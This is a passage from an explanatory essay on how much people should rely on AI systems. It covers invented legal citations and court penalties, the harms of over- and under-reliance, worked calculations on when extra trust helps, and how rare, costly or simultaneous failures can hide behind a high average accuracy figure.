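The person who decides whether to check an answer is often not the one who suffers if it is wrong. A lawyer who skips the check saves time, while the opposing side has to pay someone to search for cases that do not exist. New York judge Linda Kevins said in a January 2026 ruling that invented opinions may also harm the reputation of the judges they name as authors (quoted by AFP in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). When a court spends considerable time on fabricated arguments, "it comes at the expense of other cases", Justice Flynn of the Oregon Supreme Court told the press, according to Hoodline (2026).

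Penalties return some of this cost to the lawyer. Vaquill puts the median penalty at $3,000 among US lawyers' cases with a recorded sum. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour saves $600 by skipping two hours of checking. If the only risk were a $3,000 penalty, skipping would lose money on average only if it led to a penalty more than one time in five. The judge in the winery case worried about this kind of calculation, so the court added the other side's legal fees to fixed penalties of $500 per invented case and $1,000 per false quotation. A damaged reputation may deter lawyers more than penalties or fees do, but it will not deter people who represent themselves once and never return to court.

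Those people also have the most to lose from being too cautious. As Hicks notes, many turn to AI because they cannot get a lawyer. A general warning never to use AI for legal questions would protect them from invented citations but might leave them with no help. Someone who can hire a careful lawyer would lose much less by following the same warning.

Under-reliance also harms other people. If a doctor ignores a correct alert, the patient takes the dangerous drug. If a bank ignores a more accurate system, it turns down some applicants who would have repaid their loans. These people rarely know that better advice was available, so they have little chance to complain. A hospital that worries mainly about complaints and lawsuits may therefore be more cautious with AI than is good for its patients. The opposite may happen at a company focused on labour costs, which may not be cautious enough.

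### When more trust does good

An advertisement or a high accuracy figure may raise a user's trust in every answer, right or wrong. Whether this helps depends on who is more often right when the user and the system disagree. In the earlier example of a system that is 90% accurate and a user who is 60% accurate, only the system was right in 36 of 100 cases, and only the user was right in six. If the user switches to the system's answer in an extra tenth of the disagreements, chosen at random, they gain 3.6 right answers and lose 0.6 on average.

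The same rise in trust makes a specialist who is right 95% of the time less accurate. Under the same assumptions, out of 100 cases, only the system is right in 4.5 and only the specialist in 9.5, so the specialist gains 0.45 right answers and loses 0.95.

These sums count all mistakes equally. More generally, a uniform rise in trust does good if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

where p is the share of the new switches that replace a wrong answer with a right one, B is the benefit of such a switch, and H is the harm of replacing a right answer with a wrong one. For the 60% user, p is 36 ÷ 42, or 86%, so more trust helps as long as a harmful switch is less than six times as bad as a helpful one is good.

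The prescribing experiment gives a rough estimate of how accurate an existing kind of software must be to reduce errors overall. If both of the experiment's percentages are changes from the same error rate, the software must be right in more than about 60% of cases (86.6 ÷ (58.8 + 86.6) = 0.60). Software that was right in 90% of cases would reduce errors by about 44%, even with the automation bias seen in the experiment. These estimates assume that the experiment's cases resemble ordinary prescriptions, and that doctors respond to a wrong alert in the same way however rare wrong alerts are.

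More trust is therefore most likely to help people who are less accurate than a system, reject much of its advice and have no good way to check it. Many participants in the lay experiments were in this position. Lawyers, by contrast, can look up a cited case and read the passage, and they lose much more than they gain if more trust makes them skip this check.

### Failures that an average hides

Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead users if some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, one system makes 50 mistakes that each cost $100 to fix, while another makes 19 mistakes that cost $100 each and one that costs $10,000. The second system is 98% accurate, compared with 95% for the first, but its mistakes cost $11,900 in total, compared with $5,000. Its users may see only $100 mistakes for months and reasonably conclude that they can stop checking.

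The worst mistakes may also come when users are least prepared for them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable system may confidently predict a low risk of cancer for a case unlike its training data. A busy clinician who has seen the system succeed many times may not question the prediction. Showing a confidence score would not help if the score was high.

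Mistakes may also happen all at once. Suppose 100 clinics each use the mole app on 100 patients a week. If the app is 99% accurate and its mistakes are scattered, each clinic will have about one mistake a week. If the app is instead always right except in one week out of 100, when a faulty update makes every answer wrong, its long-run accuracy is still 99%. But in the bad week 10,000 patients get the wrong answer, perhaps more than specialists could see again in time. The clinics would also have a 59% chance of going a whole year without a mistake, which would make checking look pointless.

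Shared mistakes also weaken second opinions. If two doctors each miss 10% of melanomas independently, together they miss only 1%. But if both repeat the same app's answer, the second doctor won't catch any melanoma the app missed.

Checking a few answers helps much more against failures that come all at once than against scattered ones. A clinic that verified ten random answers a week would catch only about a tenth of the scattered mistakes. In the week of the faulty update, its first or second check would probably expose the problem, and a warning to the other 99 clinics could protect most of their patients.
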